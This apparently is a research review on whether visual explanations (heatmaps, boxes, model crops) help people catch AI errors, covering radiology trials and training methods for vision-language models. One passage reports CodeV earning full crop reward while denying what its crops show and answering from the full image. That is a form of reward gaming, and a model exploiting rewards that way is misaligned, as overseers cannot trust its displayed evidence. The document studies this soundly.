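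Ignoring a bad map was also fairly sensible here. The guesses were as accurate with a random map as with a genuine one, so people who noticed the strange map and followed the guess anyway lost no accuracy by doing so. One participant saw that the map was poor but thought "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because the biased models gave worse advice.

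*HIVE* (2021) tested heatmaps and several other visual explanations on nearly 1,000 people. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When shown four predictions with an explanation for each, they picked the correct prediction about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The explanations contained some useful information, but not enough to rely on.

Some of the methods tested in *HIVE* explain a prediction by matching parts of the image to typical examples. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that *HIVE*'s test was unfair to these methods, partly because it hid how strongly each part matched and asked people to give fine-grained numerical ratings to vague ideas. This criticism applies less to the results for heatmaps.

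People who have already made up their minds may use a heatmap differently. In Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, 12 specialist radiographers first located any abnormality on an X-ray themselves, then saw the AI's heatmap and finally its verdict. They trusted the AI more when its heatmap agreed with them, and only two said they would change their decision in response to all of its feedback. Sticking to a first decision protects against bad advice but also blocks good advice. Simply seeing the image first may not be enough, since the 220 physicians also had to open each X-ray before seeing the AI's advice.

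### True explanations beside wrong answers

An explanation can be true even when the answer is wrong, as when a system accurately describes a shadow in the left lung but names the wrong disease. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) studied this with 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but weren't radiologists. Each person judged 80 AI suggestions, about 30% of them wrong. Twenty came without an explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct.

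Overall, no format was significantly better than any other. Differences appeared when the researchers considered whether the explanation was correct. If the suggestion was wrong but the written explanation was mostly correct, people were about 10 points more likely to agree than if they saw no explanation. Heatmaps also misled people when a good map accompanied a wrong suggestion or a poor map accompanied a right one. In those cases, accuracy was 4.9 points lower than without a heatmap.

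When right suggestions came with good explanations and wrong ones with poor explanations, heatmaps and text together raised accuracy by 6.3 points. The explanations helped these doctors and students accept right suggestions and reject wrong ones. They treated a good explanation as a sign of a right answer, which works only when the quality of the explanation matches the correctness of the answer.

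In the study by Kayser and colleagues, text on its own caused the most overreliance. When the suggestion was wrong, people's accuracy was 6.2 points lower with text alone than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points lower than with both. Yet people liked text best and thought the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate, although all four systems were equally accurate. An explanation that people rate poorly may therefore still protect them better from wrong advice. The radiologists studied by Spitzer and colleagues, however, overrode wrong advice about equally often with and without written reasoning.

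A crop of the parking sign can clearly show the evidence the model used even when the model misreads a 6 as an 8. Doctors had trouble with such cases when the evidence was a faint shadow, but most drivers can read a large digit. The crop would mislead them mainly if they took its sharpness as proof that the answer was right and didn't read the sign themselves.

Some visual explanations help people catch errors. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built image classifiers that match parts of a new picture to parts of known examples. These explanations helped people reject wrong answers better than any other method in the study. When classifying everyday objects and bird species, people working with the AI could do better than either did alone. This is probably because matched parts let the user compare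 specific details, such as the beak in the photograph and the beak in a known example of the predicted species, while a heatmap only shows where the beak is.

### Why AI can still help in breast screening

AI improved breast screening in Sweden despite these risks. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read a mammogram and helped them detect suspicious findings.

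| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed later, before the next screening, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from Sánchez, who also reports that the AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Radiologists found more cancers with no more false alarms. The improvement came mostly from the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women found at screening. The decrease in cancers diagnosed later was small and could be due to chance. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

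This result doesn't contradict the experiments with wrong advice, because average accuracy depends on how often the system is wrong. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time with right suggestions and 19.8% with wrong ones. If we assume they would score 70% on their own, they would do worse with AI when 30% of the suggestions are wrong, as in the experiment, scoring 62%. If only 2% were wrong, they would score 78.5%. They would break even when about one suggestion in six is wrong.

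The same is true of missed cancers. In the test by Taib and colleagues, the system missed 14 of 40 cancers, or 35%, and readers' detection rate for those cancers was 32 percentage points lower with AI than without it. This lowers detection across all 40 cancers by about 11 points, and detection of the marked cancers would have to rise by 17 points to offset it. If a system misses only 10% of cancers and the drop on those is the same, overall detection falls by about 3 points, and a gain of less than 4 points on the other cancers offsets it. The harm is also smaller if the system mostly misses cancers that radiologists would have missed anyway.

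AI can improve screening on average even if radiologists are bad at catching its mistakes. The Swedish trial compares whole groups of women, so we can't tell which women had a cancer that a radiologist would have found without AI. It also tested the marks on the images together with the AI's sorting of mammograms into those for one radiologist and those for two, so we don't know how much of the gain came from each.

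Sánchez suggests another reason AI helps in screening. A radiologist can quickly inspect the spot a mark points to, whereas checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes nearly as much work as making one. Marks also helped doctors find growths in the colon in randomised trials. In one trial, doctors using AI found at least one growth in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it. But access to GPT-4 barely improved physicians' scores on written cases (76% compared with 74%), although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez presents this explanation as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly. If it's right, it supports using crops, which are quick to check.

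The benefit of "rarely wrong" advice may not carry over to every question people ask about a picture. GPT-6.2 Astra answered nearly all of *Humanity's First Exam* correctly, but o3, an older model, got about a quarter of MMMU-Pro wrong. A user can't easily tell whether a question about the parking sign is the kind a model usually gets right. People may also check less as a model gets better, so there would be fewer errors, but each would be more likely to go unnoticed.

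### From boxes and heatmaps to crops

No published experiment seems to have shown people a model's own crops or zooms and had them decide whether to accept its answers, though human–computer interaction research may include one. The survey *Mapping User Trust in Vision Language Models* (2025) notes that few studies of trust in AI deal with computer vision. The four people who checked the replies in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* saw models' crops, but their job was to label what the model did next. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), people judging answers about images were shown written explanations and quality scores, not crops.

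*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) has materials that could almost be used as is to test how marked image regions affect people's checking. It uses 120 requests to find an object in an everyday scene, each with one right and one wrong answer. In one version, a red box marks the object named in the answer, and the instructions call the box "Candidate Visual Evidence". The judges in the study are AI models, so a simple first step would be to show the same pictures to people, with some seeing a crop instead of the box.

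Until someone does this, the evidence from boxes and heatmaps is only a rough guide. Crops should make errors of commission easier to catch. A heatmap shows where a model supposedly looked, and the clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues had to work out what that meant for the diagnosis. A crop enlarges the evidence itself, so a person can easily see that a crop of a hedge doesn't show the hours on a sign. Most of these experiments also asked people to judge subtle medical findings. Accuracy with wrong advice was low partly because people had to find the right diagnosis as well as reject the wrong one, whereas a driver checking a sign only has to read a digit.

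Errors of omission could be worse with crops. Radiologists looked less at the unmarked parts of an image even though a box left those parts in view, and a crop removes them. The user of a chat product can go back to the photograph, but has less reason to once the sign fills the screen. The user can then easily miss a second sign on the post, or an arrow showing that the ban applies to the other side of the road.

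The boxes in the experiment with 220 physicians also differ from a model's crops in that expert radiologists drew them to look like the work of a good system, even when the advice was wrong. Models produce their own crops, which are sometimes badly placed. Users might take an obviously misplaced crop as a warning, which those boxes couldn't provide, but there is some reason for doubt because many people in the age-guessing experiment rated even random maps as reasonable. A test with crops should therefore include misplaced ones and pair them with wrong answers more often than with right ones, so that people who notice a bad crop have a reason to distrust the answer.

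## Training and display that tie confidence to evidence

A crop of the parking sign supports the answer "6 PM, 90% sure" only if five conditions hold. The crop must show the sign, and the model must read it correctly. The answer must be able to change if the sign shows a different hour, and the confidence must be able to drop if mud covers the digit. Seeing the crop must also help the user tell a right answer from a wrong one. Most proposed remedies address only one or two of these conditions.

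| What the step must do | How it can fail | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant region | The crop shows a hedge | Reward crops that contain the evidence |
| Give the model something it reads correctly | The model takes a 6 for an 8, or reports a sign in the hedge | Train on worked examples of good and bad crops |
| Be able to change the answer | The model would say 6 PM whatever the crop showed | Train on questions that the model can't answer without the crop |
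| Be able to change the confidence | The model says 90% for sharp and muddy signs alike | Reward accurate confidence on sharp and muddy versions of the same picture |
| Help the user judge | The crop makes right and wrong answers equally convincing | Change the display and test it on people |

These conditions concern only the support that the crop adds. If a model can already read the sign in the full photograph, 90% confidence may be justified without a crop.

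### Rewarding crops that show the evidence

Hou and colleagues trained CodeV with a reward for cropping the right place:

reward = a × answer score + b × average score of the tool calls

The weight b is smaller than a, so a right answer still counts most. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scores each tool call on whether the returned image gives any useful evidence. Its input includes the question and the image, but not CodeV's code or reasoning. An image that shows only one of several relevant objects still counts as useful. Large, cluttered crops get a low score, which stops CodeV from earning the reward by returning most of the photograph. Crops earn nothing on questions that need no visual search.

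The table shows how often each model gave a right answer and also made a crop that showed something the question asked about.

| Model | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeV | 68.0% | 33.5% | 13.3% |
| DeepEyes | 49.7% | 24.7% | 6.7% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 34.1% | 20.1% | 7.6% |
| Thyme | 7.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

CodeV did best on all three sets, and its accuracy was about the same as the best other model's. But on the largest images, fewer than one in five of its right answers came with a relevant crop. The test also closely resembles what the training rewarded, since in both cases a model judged whether the crop showed something relevant.

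The judge never receives what CodeV writes about a crop, so CodeV can crop the parking sign, write that no sign is visible, answer 6 PM from the full photograph, and still get the full reward. CodeV did in fact deny seeing most of the targets it was shown, so rewarding it for where it cropped did not teach it to read the crops. When Hou and colleagues corrupted its crops, it often switched to reasoning from text alone or answered directly, which helps explain why so few answers changed.

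### Rewarding crops that suffice for the answer

Liu and colleagues set a stricter standard, in which the crops must be enough to answer the question on their own. During training, Qwen2.5-VL-72B tries to answer from the crops alone. Sufficiency is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The reward is:

reward = correct + format + α × sufficiency × (average crop size / this attempt's crop size)

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1, and size is the total number of image tokens in an attempt's crops. If the average size across all attempts at the same question is 1,000 tokens, a sufficient crop of 500 tokens doubles the bonus and one of 2,000 halves it. An insufficient crop earns no bonus, however small. Without the size term, the model learned to return very large crops, sometimes the entire photograph, and training became unstable.

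The trained model's crops were sufficient for 75.9% of V\* questions overall, but the rate was 89.6% for questions about an object's attributes and 55.3% for questions about spatial relations. On HR-Bench 8K, it was 65.0% for questions about one object and 24.2% for questions about several, slightly below Pixel-Reasoner's 26.3%. The preference for small crops may partly explain these gaps, since separate tight crops of a car and a tram don't show which is on the left.

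This reward also requires only that another model could answer from the crops, not that the trained model uses them. Liu and colleagues repeated their replay test, in which the crops change but the written reasoning stays the same. Wrong crops lowered the trained model's accuracy on V\* by 3.7 points, compared with 1.0 for DeepEyes and 1.6 for Pixel-Reasoner. The 3.7-point drop, equal to seven questions, was statistically significant. The drops on the two HR-Bench sets were smaller and could be due to chance. A single mistake in the text lowered accuracy by about 17 or 18 points on all three sets. Replays understate the influence of crops, but the gain from the new reward still looks modest.

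### Choosing questions that need the crop

*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* blames decorative crops on training questions that a model can answer without zooming. To train FaithTWI, the researchers generated 13,000 questions, mostly about tiny objects in large photographs, and selected those for which the right crop would help. A question passes if:

accuracy with the photograph and the correct crop − accuracy with the photograph alone ≥ δ

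The threshold δ is the smallest gain that counts. The researchers estimate both accuracies by sampling answers from the model at its current stage of training. They give the model the correct crop, so the comparison measures how much the evidence helps, not how well the model can find it.

Suppose δ is 0.2. Early in training, the model reads a parking sign correctly in 4 of 10 tries from the photograph alone and in 9 of 10 with the crop. The gain is 0.5, so the question passes. Later, the model succeeds in 8 of 10 tries without the crop, so the gain shrinks to 0.1 and the question no longer passes. A question about a sign that nobody could read even in the crop would never pass. In the actual training, about 23% of the checked questions passed.

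The comparison can go wrong if the model zooms every time, because it then gets little practice at answering directly and its accuracy without the crop looks lower than it could be. FaithTWI therefore earns a small bonus for right answers without the tool, but only on questions where at least six of its 12 attempts are right, including at least three without the tool. On those questions, each right answer without the tool earns 0.2 on top of the usual 0.9. When the researchers kept the bonus but removed this restriction, the model had almost stopped zooming by the 24th training step. With the restriction, it still zoomed in 88.8% of attempts at the end of training.

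The researchers made some of the questions unanswerable by blurring or covering the region with the evidence, then rewarded the model for replying that the answer couldn't be determined. They also made the same edits to irrelevant parts of other photographs, whose questions kept their original answers. Otherwise, the model could have learned to give that reply whenever it saw a blur. In the parking example, the model would train on a muddy sign and on a clear sign beside a muddy hedge.

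Removing parts of the method shows what each part contributed. The first column lists how often the model correctly reported whether the target was in a crop. The second lists its score on HaloQuest, a benchmark that tests whether models make up visual details.

| Version | Crop reports that were correct | HaloQuest |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.5% | 70.7% |
| No bonus for tool-free answers | 92.6% | 56.7% |
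| No selection and no bonus | 91.9% | 62.0% |
| No unanswerable questions | 91.5% | 31.7% |
| No worked examples | 51.9% | 34.2% |

Selecting questions, the paper's main idea, explains little of FaithTWI's success at reading crops. Selection and the bonus together added 2.6 points, while the 1,000 worked examples made a difference of more than 40. When the first crop in an example misses the target, the training skips the turn that requested that crop, so the model is trained to recover from a miss but not to make one.

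Selection improved the answers more. FaithTWI scored 77.3% on HR-Bench 8K, compared with 71.9% with neither selection nor the bonus. It also scored 5.8 points higher with its crop tool than without, so the crops seem to change some of its answers. The unanswerable questions had their largest effect on HaloQuest, where the score more than doubled.

### Training the confidence itself

None of these three methods trains stated confidence. FaithTWI can decline to answer, but its stated confidence could still be 90% every time it does answer. Xiao and colleagues did train stated confidence, yet Yang and colleagues found that it hardly changed when the trace was flawed.

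*SAVOR* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence in its answer and in each visual detail it mentions, such as a colour or a count. The reward includes a squared penalty, like the Brier score, for each confidence. The penalty compares confidence in the answer with whether the answer was right, and confidence in a detail with whether image annotations, text recognition or similar evidence confirm it. If the model writes "the last digit is a 6" with 90% confidence and the digit is an 8, it loses reward even if the final answer is right.

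The model first answers from the full picture. If its confidence is below 50%, the software crops the area that received the most attention inside the network, and the model answers again. It returns the new answer if its confidence is now at least 50%, and otherwise replies "I am not sure."

Ding and colleagues report that training with a confidence reward improved calibration on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. On the hardest part of the set, the expected calibration error was 0.085 with the reward and 0.272 after similar training without it.

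That result is probably weak evidence about the crops. A well-calibrated model should rarely have less than 50% confidence in its answer to a yes-or-no question, because if it gives "yes" a 40% chance, it should answer "no" with 60% confidence. The second look would therefore rarely happen. The method also adds that look after training, so the model doesn't learn directly from the reward how a crop should change its confidence. The final output can also hide a conflict between the two looks. If the model first reads 6 PM with 45% confidence and then 8 PM with 60%, the user sees only "8 PM, 60%".

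A Brier penalty could tie confidence to the crop more directly if the training pictures came in pairs. Suppose a model reads 95% of sharp signs and 55% of muddy ones correctly, and the two kinds are equally common. If its stated confidence is 75% for every sign, its calibration error is zero and its average penalty is about 0.19. If its stated confidence is 95% for sharp signs and 55% for muddy ones, the penalty falls to about 0.15. Because the type of question is the same within each pair, the penalty can fall this way only if the model's confidence depends on the picture. Edited photographs like FaithTWI's could supply the pairs.

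However, stated numbers may be too coarse to show small changes. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that confidence on coding tasks clustered at a few values, even after training for calibration, and that right and wrong answers shared those values. A user might therefore see 90% before and after a crop even though the model's internal probability had changed. The paper attributes the clustering partly to having models write their confidence as text, and its alternative is to compute confidence in a way that training can adjust directly.

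### Scores beside an explanation

A better display can help people even if the model's own confidence is unreliable. *Believing without Seeing* adds two scores to a model's written explanation. For visual fidelity, GPT-4o turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the picture and then answers them while looking at it. The score is the share of "yes" answers, so an explanation with invented details should score low. Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation favours the chosen answer over the alternatives:

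contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer / total support for all the answers

A separate model estimates the support after the software has hidden any mention of the answers in the explanation.

In one example, a model answered "noon" for a photograph taken in the afternoon. Its explanation mentioned a clock on a building without giving the time, and wrongly claimed that the shadows put the sun at its highest point. The explanation scored 0.50 for visual fidelity. It supported "noon" at 0.98 but also "afternoon" at 0.72, so its contrastiveness was 0.57.

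The researchers then asked people to judge whether a model's answers were right without seeing the pictures, as a blind user would have to. Each version of the display had 30 participants per set of questions. On questions about everyday photographs, adding the product of the two scores to the explanation raised people's accuracy by 11.1 points over the explanation alone. Participants accepted wrong answers 15.4 points less often and rejected right ones 5.3 points less often, so the scores were informative by the definition used for crops.

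The figures leave out "unsure" responses, so part of the gain could come from people declining to judge hard cases. The scores also worked less well on questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs, where GPT-4o's right answers had slightly lower combined scores on average than its wrong ones. The difference wasn't significant, and the paper mostly attributes it to a strict answer key that marked valid answers as wrong.

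People responded much more to the score than to its label. Relabelling the same score as general "AI confidence" made almost no difference. When the researchers kept the label fixed and varied the score, better-calibrated scores went with better decisions, although the researchers compared only a few kinds of score. A poorly calibrated score could presumably mislead people just as easily under a reassuring label. A list showing which details GPT-4o had confirmed was about as effective as the fidelity score, and sometimes slightly more so.

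For the parking sign, a fidelity check might have another model answer the question "Is the last digit a 6?", but that model may misread the digit in the same way. A user who can see the crop can check the digit directly and needs the score less.

Seeing the picture isn't always enough to judge a system, though. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, asked 160 people to rate systems that answered questions about pictures. People always saw the pictures in colour, but for half the items the system had received a greyscale version. One system answered that the season was fall "because the trees are green and the grass is dry", although it had no colour information. Explanations generally made the systems seem more competent, however well they actually performed, though the researchers had hoped they would expose the handicap. Showing people the greyscale image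 would probably have revealed the problem. A displayed crop also shows people what the model received.

### Failed looks and changes in confidence

A product that shows only the last crop hides any earlier readings that conflict with it. The product's software has every returned image, so it can show the failures even if the model's output omits them.

FaithTWI reports some of its own failures. In 48.5% of cases where its first crop missed the target, it zoomed again and then answered that the question was unanswerable. That answer was wrong, since the questions did have answers, but the user would at least know that the search had failed.

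Showing every crop can make users trust an answer too much. *Believing without Seeing* tested scores and short descriptions, not long traces, but people in other experiments trusted longer explanations more without getting better at judging them. Five failed crops in a row might look like careful work. A short line such as "three looks: 8, 8, 6" would make the conflict obvious, and the user could open the crops to check them.

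The display could also show the model's confidence before and after each step. If it shows "6 PM: 60% before zooming, 82% after", the user can see that much of the confidence depends on the crop. If it shows "90% before, 90% after", the crop probably at most confirmed the answer, so the user can give it little extra weight, even if the image is very sharp.

Developers would need to check these pairs of confidence numbers before showing them. As with any step, average confidence in the first answer should be about the same before and after the crop. If it nearly always rises, the display will make a habitual increase look like a response to evidence. Asking for the first number could also influence the second, because the model can read what it has already written.

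### One test for the model and its users

One experiment could cover most of the five conditions. It would use 200 photographs of parking signs that are illegible at the size the model first receives but legible in a crop from the original. The developer supplies the crop tool, so the test can include closed models too, as Wang and colleagues point out.

The model first gives an answer and its confidence. The run then splits into two copies. One receives the crop of the sign, and the other a crop of a hedge from the same photograph. Each copy gives a final answer and states how likely its *first* answer is to be right. If the model switches from 8 PM at 60% to 6 PM at 90%, its confidence in 8 PM should have dropped sharply, but comparing only the 60% and the 90% would miss this. Some extra runs should skip the early request for an answer and confidence, to check whether it changes the later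 confidence.

Here are invented results for four models whose first answers are right 60% of the time. The percentages are average confidence in the first answer.

| Pattern | Before the crop | After the sign, first answer right | After the sign, first answer wrong | After the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the sign | 60% | 90% | 15% | 60% |
| Rises after any crop | 60% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
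| Never moves | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Misreads the sign | 60% | 90% | 80% | 60% |

Reading the sign raises the model's confidence in its right answers and leads it to drop most of its wrong ones. Its average confidence after the crop is still 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 15% = 60%. The hedge has no effect because it contains no information about the hour.

If a model's confidence rises after any crop, whatever the crop shows, the model is responding to the act of zooming. Someone who tested it only with real crops on questions it got right would see confidence rise from 60% to 90% and might think the content of the crop justified the increase.

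Confidence that never changes is generally harder to interpret. Constant 90% confidence would be justified for a model that could read every sign at first glance and was right 90% of the time. Here the signs were illegible and the model was right only 60% of the time, so its 90% confidence was unjustified.

The model that misreads the sign responds to what the crop contains, because a crop of the hedge doesn't change its confidence. But a crop of the sign makes it more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones, perhaps because it reads the digit it predicted. It already crops the right place, so rewarding it for that wouldn't help. It needs practice at reading, which worked examples like FaithTWI's could provide.

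The second half of the experiment tests users. The researchers pick 100 right and 100 wrong final answers from the runs with the real crop and show them to two groups of people. Both groups see the same answers with the same stated confidence, but only one group sees the crops. These are some invented outcomes:

| What people see | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions, of 200 |
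|---|---|---|---|
| Crop hidden | 75 | 50 | 125 |
| Crop shown, and it informs | 85 | 30 | 155 |
| Crop shown, and it persuades | 88 | 63 | 125 |
| Crop shown, and it spreads doubt | 62 | 37 | 125 |

When seeing the model's image crop makes people more doubtful in general, they accept fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones, so a drop in accepted wrong answers is not enough to show progress. The researchers should also separate wrong answers with a misplaced crop from those where the crop was good but the model misread it. People may easily notice a misplaced crop and still accept an answer with a misread digit.

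To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40% in how often people accept wrong answers, the study would need about 385 independent judgments of wrong answers in each group, and more if each person judges several.

The two halves are most useful together. If the model reads the sign and the crop helps people judge the answer, a product can reasonably show both the crop and the confidence. If the model reads the sign but the crop only makes people more likely to believe the answer, they probably can't check it, perhaps because they don't know the script. The confidence is still worth showing, and a comparison of two similar letters might let people use the crop to check the answer.

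Even if a model's confidence rises after any crop, its crops could still help users catch mistakes that its confidence doesn't reflect. In that case, the product should show the crop and leave out the confidence percentage. If the crop only makes users trust the answer more, showing it gives them another reason to believe a percentage that would have been just as high after an irrelevant image.
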